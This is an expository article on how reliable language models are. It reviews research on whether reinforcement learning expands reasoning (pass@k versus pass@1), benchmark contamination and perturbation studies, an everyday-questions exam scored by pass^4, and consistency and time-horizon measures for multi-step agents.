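| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| 1% | 8% | 28% |
| 10% | 57% | 97% |

If a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, about one in 13 groups of eight attempts will contain a success. Over thousands of problems, that is enough to get training started. Reinforcing each success makes the next one more likely, and by the time the success rate reaches 10%, most groups contain at least one. Progress starts slowly and then speeds up, so to outside observers a new ability can seem to appear suddenly.

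If the model never solves a problem, reinforcement learning has no successes on that problem to reinforce. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this lack of successes affects exactly the problems that would extend what the model can do. The model may still improve on them indirectly, because training on other problems changes the same weights.

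### The crossing curves

If training mostly makes existing successes more common, the trained model should lose its lead once the original model gets enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights, Llama-3.1-8B, and six benchmarks ranging from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to the AIME, a difficult American school competition. They also tested models on programming and questions about images. On the hardest benchmarks, each model got 1,024 attempts per problem.

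The trained models were clearly better at pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. On this measure, the base models, which had not had the reinforcement learning, caught up with the trained models and then overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

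Yue and colleagues also followed one 7-billion-weight model through its training on competition mathematics:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps. After that, the model mainly got better at its training problems, while the range of new problems it could solve at all shrank.

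A model can improve on average and still lose the ability to solve some problems. For example, a base model might solve each of ten problems in 10% of attempts. After training, it might solve nine of them in 60% of attempts and never solve the tenth. Its pass@1 would rise from 10% to 54%, but the base model would almost certainly solve all ten if given 256 attempts at each. Something similar happened on the 30 AIME problems from 2024, where a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23.

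*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a small model answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Its average success rate on a single attempt was already 23.5%, so these successes were not especially rare.

The trained model doesn't always fall behind the base model when both get many attempts. In the training run above, it was still slightly ahead at pass@256 on an easier benchmark after 150 steps (97.2% against 96.2%), and fell behind only later in training.

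### Lucky guesses

A model that gets the right answer at least once in hundreds of attempts hasn't necessarily solved the problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On 25 GSM8K problems, the base model succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts, but for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. On the AIME, the same was true for five out of six problems, leaving out one unclear case. They also found the crossing in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

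Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked far more answers by using another language model to judge the reasoning. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the final answer were correct. By this standard, a trained 32-billion-weight model outperformed its base model at every k up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on Minerva. The judge can make mistakes, although Wen and colleagues had it judge each solution several times and checked some of its judgments by hand.

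Guessing probably inflates the base models' scores on hard problems with short numerical answers. It is a less convincing explanation for their scores on programming problems, though the evidence there is mixed too. Wen and colleagues cite another trained model, AceReason-Nemotron, that kept its lead on a set of programming problems.

There is also a mathematical reason not to treat pass@k as a measure of dependable ability. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, define $G(\tau)$ as the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction $\tau$ of its attempts, and show that

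$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

At k = 256, over 99% of the weight in this average falls on success rates below 2%. Pass@256 therefore measures whether a model ever succeeds and is almost unaffected by how regularly it does. It can fall even when the model becomes much more reliable.

### Can training add solutions the base model lacked?

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied does not give models fundamentally new ways of reasoning. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that new solutions do appear but that losses elsewhere hide them. Their argument starts from the groups of eight. If one answer in eight is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is

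$$1-(7/8)^{256} \approx 1 - 10^{-15}.$$

More practice on that problem can't improve its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so the model may stop solving other problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly finds that the losses occur on problems the base model rarely solves. If none of the rare correct solutions appears in the training groups, the model can settle on a wrong approach before it has seen a right one.

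Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on the same set of about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 rounds. Between rounds 5 and 20, its average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. The base model could probably already solve some of the newly solved problems occasionally, because a model with a 0.1% success rate on a problem has a 77% chance of failing it 256 times in a row.

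The better evidence comes from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight answers had failed. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The model could learn from these groups, which normally teach it nothing, because Chen and colleagues used a variant that doesn't subtract the group average and gives every failure a negative reward. The model learned to avoid its usual wrong answers, which made other answers more likely.

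#### Longer training

The 2025 project ProRL trained models with reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) write in *RL Grokking Recipe* that this expanded what a model could solve on puzzles with shapes made of letters, where the base model did poorly. Wen and colleagues note that the ProRL team also acknowledged losses in pass@k, and suspected that earlier experiments had stuck to one subject and stopped before any real exploration could begin.

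*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the results by proposing two stages. In the first, training exploits solutions that already work, which can narrow the model's range, and in the second, exploration widens it. *BroRL* (2025) argues for sampling more answers per problem instead of only adding training steps. Sampling more answers also makes a rare success more likely to turn up.

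Training length can't be the only factor, since pass@256 kept falling in the longer runs by both Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. Those runs repeated a limited set of mathematics problems, so the variety of tasks may be as important as the number of steps.

#### A sudden jump from zero

Sun and colleagues chose problems that their base model could not solve. They adapted *Manufactoria*, an old computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a small programming language for it that no model could have seen in training. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence, such as green-green-red-blue-blue. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each.

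Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, as expected. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. The model made some progress for about 100 steps but produced hardly any complete solutions. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for roughly 450 more steps and then rose sharply to nearly 100%, including on 100 puzzles held back for testing.

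They call this grokking, but the resemblance is partly superficial. The modular addition network had fitted its training data long before it generalized, whereas this model was still failing its training puzzles until the jump. Partial credit had raised its success rate from zero to very low, and from there reinforcement learning would produce slow and then rapid growth even without grokking.

This method doesn't always work. On a harder family of puzzles, the rate of complete solutions stayed at zero. Practice on easier puzzles could replace the partial credit, but only if the puzzles were the right kind. Pattern-matching puzzles prepared the model for the sequence puzzles, while equally difficult puzzles about reading colours as binary numbers did not.

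Cai and colleagues overcame a success rate of zero by using solutions from outside the model. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning, which made the model use the teacher's new ideas regularly. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

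By 2026 the two camps disagreed less. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that reinforcement learning mainly selects among existing solutions where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of what the base model can do. This view fits most of these results, although "new" is hard to distinguish from "extremely rare", because no finite number of failures proves that a success rate is zero.

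### Altered rules and harder tasks

Besides repeating attempts at familiar kinds of problem, we can test reliability by changing the task after training. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used this test to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Both methods started from the same copy of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and used the same amount of computation.

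In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model trained with compass directions ("north", "southeast") and had to use relative ones ("left", "slightly right") in the test. The prompt always included the rule that applied.

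| Task under the altered rule | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as a picture | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Streets described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Streets shown as pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card figures are the percentage of games won, and the street figures are the percentage of individual steps that were correct. Supervised fine-tuning made the model stick to the old rule, and it almost lost its ability to navigate with the new one. Reinforcement learning helped on all four tasks, but a model that wins 15% of card games is still far from reliable. The gain also depended on how many times the model could revise its answer after feedback from a checker during training. Success under the altered card rule rose by 6 percentage points with ten rounds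 of checking, but by only 0.5 with one round.

Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning failed when the model had no fine-tuning, because its rambling answers couldn't earn rewards, and when the model had already been fine-tuned too long on the old rule. The difference between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning may not be fundamental. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the cause in the training data and proposes to narrow the gap by filtering the fine-tuning examples.

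Dragoi and colleagues tested reliability and transfer together, which is a more direct test of the claim. They trained a 7-billion-weight model on five kinds of mathematics problem and tested it on versions outside the training range. Before training, it solved only 1.1% of these problems at least 80% of the time. Afterwards it solved between 12% and 23% that reliably, depending on the training method. Some of the new reliability therefore carried over to altered problems, but even with the best method, more than three quarters were still not solved that reliably. In another test, they trained on equations and polynomials and tested on integrals. The share solved at least 80% of the time rose from 40% to between 48% and 56% with four methods, and fell to 34% with a fifth.

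How far the task changes makes a big difference. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, using only basic versions of six kinds of scene:

| Test scenes | Complete solutions after training |
|---|---|
| Basic, as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | under 10% |
| New combinations of trained skills | 60–70% |
| Qualitatively new motion, such as perfectly periodic bouncing | near 0% |

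The model's success on the combinations is the most impressive result, since it had solved almost none of them before. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining skills is easy in programs because the model can join two pieces of code without inventing a new method. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) notes that the gains from reinforcement learning do not yet extend to robust reasoning over many consecutive steps.

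### Did the mechanism change?

These success rates don't measure what happens inside the network. Yue and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the trained model draws on what the base model could already do. They found that the trained model's answers were among those the base model was most likely to write, but they tested this on only two problems.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested 13 checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on grade-school mathematics problems. They planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions and trained probes to detect them from the model's internal values. On their scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every checkpoint, with no clear trend, while pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Similar probes easily told early checkpoints from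 late ones at the final answer, scoring 0.93, but could barely do so during the reasoning steps. Training apparently changed how the model arrived at its final answer more than how it represented mistakes.

This agrees with Dalton's finding that a larger Olmo model carried digits internally about as well before reinforcement learning as after it, but it is weak evidence that nothing important changed. Bangera and Gupta had an improvement of only 3.3 percentage points to explain, and a network could learn a new way to solve problems without getting better at recognizing planted errors. Their first checkpoint also came after 200 steps of training, so they may have missed earlier changes. In the model studied in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, about 86% of the strengthening of internal features happened within the first 50 steps, and most of it was related to the format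 of the answers. A further 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau then raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which suggests slower changes in reasoning can follow the quick ones.

The *Manufactoria* puzzles would be the best place to look for a new circuit replacing old ones, since the model jumped suddenly from no observed successes to near-perfect performance. But Sun and colleagues tracked only rewards and success rates, so the model may have formed a new circuit or just quickly come to use a solution that its old circuits could already produce.

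## Elementary questions, reworded and repeated

The cases so far mostly followed single networks through training. Simple questions are a good way to compare successive generations of models, because researchers have asked them in many versions and anyone can check the answers. The results fit the claim that early performance is unreliable, but we can learn little from them about mechanisms. Some of the apparent delay before models become reliable also comes from how researchers count successes.

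### New problems of the same kind

GSM8K is a set of school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By mid-2024, the best models got over 95% of them right. But the questions and answers had been online for three years, and companies train language models on text from the internet. If test questions or close copies of them end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination, a model can score well partly from memory.

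For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. One GSM8K problem is to work out how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. One GSM1k problem is to find the price per share at which Lee must sell six shares, bought at $40 each, to make a $24 profit.

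The comparison is valid only if the two sets are equally hard. People shown four old problems and one new one picked the new one 22% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In timed tests, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones.

The worst model lost 8 percentage points on the new problems. Phi-2, a small model, lost about 6 but still solved more than half of them, so it had not just memorized answers. The leading models lost almost nothing. Models that gave the GSM8K text a higher probability, a sign that they may have seen it in training, tended to lose more, but the relationship was loose, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Zhang and colleagues suspect that GSM8K also influences models indirectly, such as when developers choose the checkpoint that scores best on it.

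Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of this problem. It seems unlikely that Mistral kept the test questions away from its largest model only, so Zhang and colleagues lean towards the view that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, even if it has seen the test. That would fit the claim that models come to rely more on rules than on memory, but the evidence comes from comparing stronger and weaker models, not from following one model as it changes.

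### Changed names, changed numbers and small kiwis

GSM1k tests models on new problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) instead tested them on the same problems with different details. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions each. They also wrote harder versions with extra clauses, and versions with a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

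In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
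| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-27b | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Extra clauses make a problem longer and harder, so a lower score on those problems isn't necessarily a sign of brittleness. An irrelevant statement shouldn't affect the score, but adding one lowered GPT-4o's by 32 percentage points and Phi-3-mini's by 67. The strongest model in the study, o1-preview, did well on problems with extra clauses, but irrelevant statements still lowered its score by about 19 points.

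Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. They infer this mechanism from the models' behaviour alone. A narrower explanation would be that the models had learned to use every number in a word problem, which nearly always works on school exercises.

Some of the added statements are also confusing. One question asks how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and the o1 models left the donated items out of the calculation. A human might also wonder why the donation is in the question. The kiwi question is not ambiguous in this way.

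### Were the drops real?

The results for changed names and numbers drew a statistical objection. Mirzadeh and colleagues took a model's score on the 100 original questions as exact and tested whether its 50 new scores differed from it. As Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argue in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), the original score is also uncertain and the test should allow for that. For a model that gets 85 of 100 questions right, the standard error is

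$$100\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{100}} \approx 3.6 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Phi-3-mini's drop from 85.0% to 80.7% is only slightly larger than that. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they don't share those assumptions.

They also regard the variation between the 50 tests as a sign of fragility. Phi-3-mini's scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points. Suppose the model solves template $i$ with probability $p_i$ when someone fills in the blanks at random. The standard deviation of its score over 100 templates is then

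$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

This would be 3.9 points if Phi-3-mini had an 80.7% chance of solving each template, like the imaginary Model A, and zero if it always solved some templates and never solved the others, like Model B. The real model is again somewhere between the two.

Some brittleness remains. Mirzadeh and colleagues switched off the random choice of words for nearly all the models, so Phi-3-mini must have solved some problems with one set of names and numbers and failed them with another. Changing the numbers had a larger effect than changing the names.

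For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the scores on the variants. That would be very unlikely if each model had an even and independent chance of scoring above or below the centre, but all the models answered the same 100 originals, so they would all have benefited if those happened to be slightly easier. The variants do have somewhat more three-digit answers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues found that the two models they checked could add numbers of that size almost perfectly. Contamination probably explains part of the difference, but the scores aren't enough to work out how much.

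Noise of this size can't explain the results for irrelevant statements, where GPT-4o fell from 95% to 63%.

These scores are more than two years old, too old to describe current models. Even in the 2024 results, the stronger models were much less easily distracted. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, retests the idea on frontier models of 2026. Its author was frustrated that people still often cite the 2024 paper, and had seen no follow-up work showing that the problem had gone away. A newer exam covers a wider range of simple questions and is a harder test for today's models, though it doesn't isolate the effect of an irrelevant statement.

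### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) on November 24, 2026. It tests two kinds of reliability together by varying each question and repeating it. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. In one question, the model gets a picture of a neon sign and must list the colour of the third letter of each word. In another, it must count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. Other questions involve simple sums, everyday physics or instructions about what an answer must not contain.

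The main score is family pass^4. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, which means 16 correct answers out of 16. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes the more lenient score, family pass@4, as solving a family at least once.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, including leading models and cheaper, faster ones. The top five got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and scored 100% on family pass@4, but averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Faisal reports 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's flagship, and 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The weakest model scored 18.6% on family pass^4, even though its family pass@4 was at least 98.5%.

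If one correct answer anywhere in a family is enough for family pass@4, a model could fail three of the four variants every time and still get full credit. A score of 100% would then show that the model can solve some version of each problem, but not that it can solve every version and just does so inconsistently.

### What a 98% success rate means over 16 answers

Small error rates add up over 16 answers as they do over the steps of a long task. If mistakes occur independently and equally often on every prompt, the chance of a perfect run is:

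| Success rate per answer | 4 correct out of 4 | 16 correct out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 19% |
| 96% | 85% | 52% |
| 98% | 92% | 72% |
| 99% | 96% | 85% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% |

If its errors were spread at random, a model that is right 98% of the time would therefore fail more than a quarter of the families. The top five models did better than that. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single attempts right, which would give a family pass^4 of 70% under the same assumption, but it scored 92.4%.

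The errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families. Each model answered every prompt six times, so Astra gave 3,264 answers, of which about 72 were wrong. If those errors were scattered at random, they would affect about 40% of the 136 families, but Astra lost credit equivalent to only about ten. It seems to be reliable on most of these questions and unreliable on a few. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern in the customer-service tests of 2024, though it performed far worse overall.

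The measure also penalizes occasional errors heavily. There are 15 ways to choose four of six answers, and if one of the six is wrong, only 5 of those choices exclude it. Under the standard estimate of pass^k, a model that gets one answer wrong therefore loses two thirds of the credit for that family. Fractional credit would also explain Astra's score of 92.4%, which falls between 125 and 126 of the 136 families.

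### Misreading pictures

Across the 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of the wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23% (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Only 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include pictures, which implies that models gave wrong answers at least roughly twice as often on questions with pictures as on those with text only.

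Letting the models reason for longer before answering helped far less with visual questions than with text and symbols. One plausible reason is that written reasoning can catch a mistake in a calculation but is less useful if the model has misread the picture. If it counts five mugs where there are six, it may just reason more carefully from the wrong number. The overall results don't establish that this is the cause, but they are a reason not to treat "answering simple questions" as a single ability that becomes reliable all at once.

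Models can also be wrong every time. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents a visual test that Elorian built with Scale AI. One question shows a library shelf and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the gaps between the books, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each said no on all three attempts, so their answers to this question were consistently wrong rather than brittle across attempts.

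Such steady agreement can also be a sign that the question is flawed. In another question, the models had to say from which side a traveller entered a painted landscape. The official answer is the bottom edge, and all three models chose the lower-left side every time. They may have failed to trace the path, but the two answers are close enough that it is worth checking how many people agree with the official one. If the question is flawed, repeating it only makes the models look consistently wrong.

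### Questions chosen because models fail them

The First Exam over-represents simple questions that models get wrong. In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues tested possible seed questions four times on each of five models and kept only those that drew at least one wrong answer. The seeds also had to have "shock value", meaning that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. The project started from embarrassing mistakes that people had shared on social media.

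This filter strongly favours questions that models find difficult. If all five models have a 2% chance of getting a question wrong on each attempt, the chance of at least one error in 20 attempts is $1-0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. At an error rate of 0.1%, it is about 2%, so the first kind of question is about 17 times as likely to get into the exam. The family pass^4 of 85.8% therefore doesn't measure the reliability of leading models on everyday questions, which is probably higher.

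Comparisons between models are more reliable, but the filter could affect those too. Two of the five models were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. A weakness specific to either Google's or Anthropic's models had eight chances to bring a question into the exam, while one specific to OpenAI's had four. If new models share their predecessors' weaknesses, this would slightly favour OpenAI, whose models had the two highest scores on single attempts.

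The questions were selected without the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which now get nearly all of them right. Some of this may reflect rapid progress since the spring. But one error in 20 attempts can also be bad luck, and the five original models would probably do better on many of these questions if tested again.

People also get some of these questions wrong. At least three of four human raters had to answer each seed question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The top five models scored higher. The human figure can't be compared with family pass^4, because a person who gets 91% of single questions right would also make mistakes in many sets of 16.

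The exam is better protected against contamination than GSM8K was, because Google DeepMind published only 112 of the prompts and keeps the other 432 private. Testing a commercial model still means sending the questions to the company that runs it, which could then train on them. Zhang and colleagues accepted the same risk with GSM1k because they assumed that companies don't usually train on such data.

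### Old abilities and new ones

Most of the First Exam tests abilities that language models had well before 2026, such as doing simple sums and following simple instructions. Even the weakest of the 18 models gave at least one correct answer in nearly every question family. The exam therefore measures how close these abilities are to perfect. It shows that an ability can remain somewhat unreliable long after it first appears, at least on questions chosen to expose its weak spots, but it can't show whether new abilities start out brittle.

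The word problems of 2024 are better evidence on that point, because some of the models had only partly learned to solve them. Phi-2 solved 53% of the original questions, but only 41% with new names and numbers and 11% with an irrelevant statement added. GPT-4o was robust to new names and numbers but not to irrelevant statements, which affected o1-preview less. This suggests that an ability can become robust to one kind of change well before another. But Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models of different sizes from different companies at about the same time, rather than following one line of models from its first successes to reliable performance.

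Reliability also seems to arrive late for a purely mathematical reason. Suppose a model's success rate on a type of question rises smoothly from 0% to 100% over several generations. In 16 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success passes 50% when the success rate is only about 4%, while the chance that all 16 succeed doesn't pass 50% until the rate reaches about 96%. A gradually improving model will therefore succeed occasionally long before it succeeds consistently, even if it uses the same method throughout. We would expect the gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 whether or not the mechanism changed.

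A fairer test would give the same questions to each new generation of models, starting with one that can barely answer them. The private part of the First Exam could do this for abilities that are still weak, such as reading positions in pictures, if its questions stay the same. Google DeepMind is running a public competition until December 15, 2026, for everyday questions that current models get wrong, and Rojas expects the winning entries to help shape future versions. If questions that models fail keep replacing the ones they can answer, scores could stay low even while models become more reliable.

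## Multi-step agent tasks: does reliability keep up with ability?

An agent has to complete a series of actions, such as searching a database, running a program and reading its output, and one mistake can ruin the result. Two groups have measured how agents changed from one model generation to the next, and their findings seem to disagree. Researchers at Princeton University found that agents have become much more accurate since 2024 but only slightly more reliable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the tasks models complete 80% of the time have grown longer about as fast as the tasks they complete half the time.

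Both findings can be true, because the two groups measure reliability differently. Both findings support the claim that early performance is unreliable, and METR's data also show that models later become reliable at tasks of a given length. Neither group looked inside the models, so we can't tell from the results whether a new mechanism is responsible.

### Fifteen models under changing conditions

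In the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running every task five times. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant that must browse the web, work with files and combine what it finds. In the airline part of τ-bench, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated customers. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

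The researchers also varied the conditions, using GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of every instruction. In some runs, the agent's tools failed at random with a probability of 20%, and in others the tools used different names or date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence, and another language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules, such as changing a booking without checking the customer's identity.

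| What the test measures | Result across model generations |
|---|---|
| Same outcome on repeated runs (consistency) | Low, with little improvement |
| Accuracy after rewording | Varies widely between models, modest gains in the latest |
| Accuracy with failing tools or changed formats | Close to normal for most models |
| Average confidence matches average success (calibration) | Clearly better in recent models |
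| Confidence is higher on successes than on failures (discrimination) | Generally better on τ-bench, no better or even worse on GAIA |
| Following the rules (compliance) | Clearly better in recent models |

An agent can be well calibrated but poor at discrimination, which means telling its successes from its failures. For example, an agent that completes 60% of its tasks and always states a confidence of 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check.

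Surprisingly, agents cope better with a failing tool than with a rephrased request. A tool failure usually produces an error message and the agent can try again, whereas nothing alerts it that it has misread an instruction. Rabanser and colleagues caution that they tested only some of the faults and format changes that agents meet in practice.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs differ more. In the study, agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but take them in a different order. The way the study scores consistency could also explain part of the pattern.

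### A perfect score for always failing

If an agent succeeds on a task with probability $p$, the variance of its outcome is $p(1-p)$, which is largest, at 0.25, when $p$ is one half. Rabanser and colleagues define consistency as one minus the share of this maximum:

$$C = 1 - \frac{p(1-p)}{0.25} = (2p-1)^2.$$

They estimate $p$ from the five runs and average $C$ over all tasks.

| Chance of success, $p$ | Consistency | Chance that all five runs succeed |
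|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 59% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |

An agent that fails on every run is perfectly consistent, so consistency should fall to zero and then rise again as later models learn the task. A model that succeeds 90% of the time gets the same consistency score as one that succeeds 10% of the time, although only the first is of much use. Consistency can therefore look flat over several generations while the chance of five successes in a row rises from almost zero to more than half.

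This is deliberate, since Rabanser and colleagues wanted measures that don't simply repeat the accuracy score. But a small model can therefore score higher on consistency than a larger one by always failing tasks that the larger one sometimes solves. The rewording score is a ratio of two accuracies, so a model that solves only 10% of the tasks under each wording gets the maximum score.

With only five runs, the dip is also shallower than in the table. Five runs can't split evenly, and the estimated consistency of a task with even odds averages 0.2 instead of 0. (An early version of the study contained a mistake in the consistency calculation, which readers spotted.)

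The same dip in consistency should appear on tasks of medium difficulty, because an agent would always solve the easiest tasks, always fail the hardest and vary on those in between. Rabanser and colleagues mostly didn't find this U-shape across GAIA's three difficulty levels. For a typical model, consistency steadily rose or fell as the tasks got harder. This may be because three levels are too few to show both sides of the U. A weak model would become more consistent as it went from occasional success to constant failure, and a strong one less consistent as it went from constant success to occasional failure.

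The formula also sets a minimum consistency for a given accuracy. The average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of their average, so a model with overall accuracy $a$ must have a consistency of at least $(2a-1)^2$. That is 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, the Princeton team's summary, concludes that scaling alone will not solve the reliability problem. That may be true of the models tested so far, but any method that raises accuracy close to 100% on a set of tasks will also make models consistent on them.

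The evidence is fairly limited, with 26 tasks in one benchmark and a single agent program for each. It is still good evidence that accuracy gains in the middle of the range don't make agents much more consistent.

### Time horizons

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt each task against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent then attempts the task six times. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, which can be written as

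$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H_{50})^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human working time, $H_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For the 80% horizon, setting $p = 0.8$ gives

$$H_{80} = \frac{H_{50}}{4^{1/\beta}}.$$

If $\beta = 1$, a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. The agent's own working time is usually several times shorter than these horizons, which do not measure it.

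According to a summary of METR's results by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes for its predecessor, o3. Between the two, Grok 4 had taken the record at 50%, with 1 hour 50 minutes, but it did not beat o3's 20 minutes at 80%.

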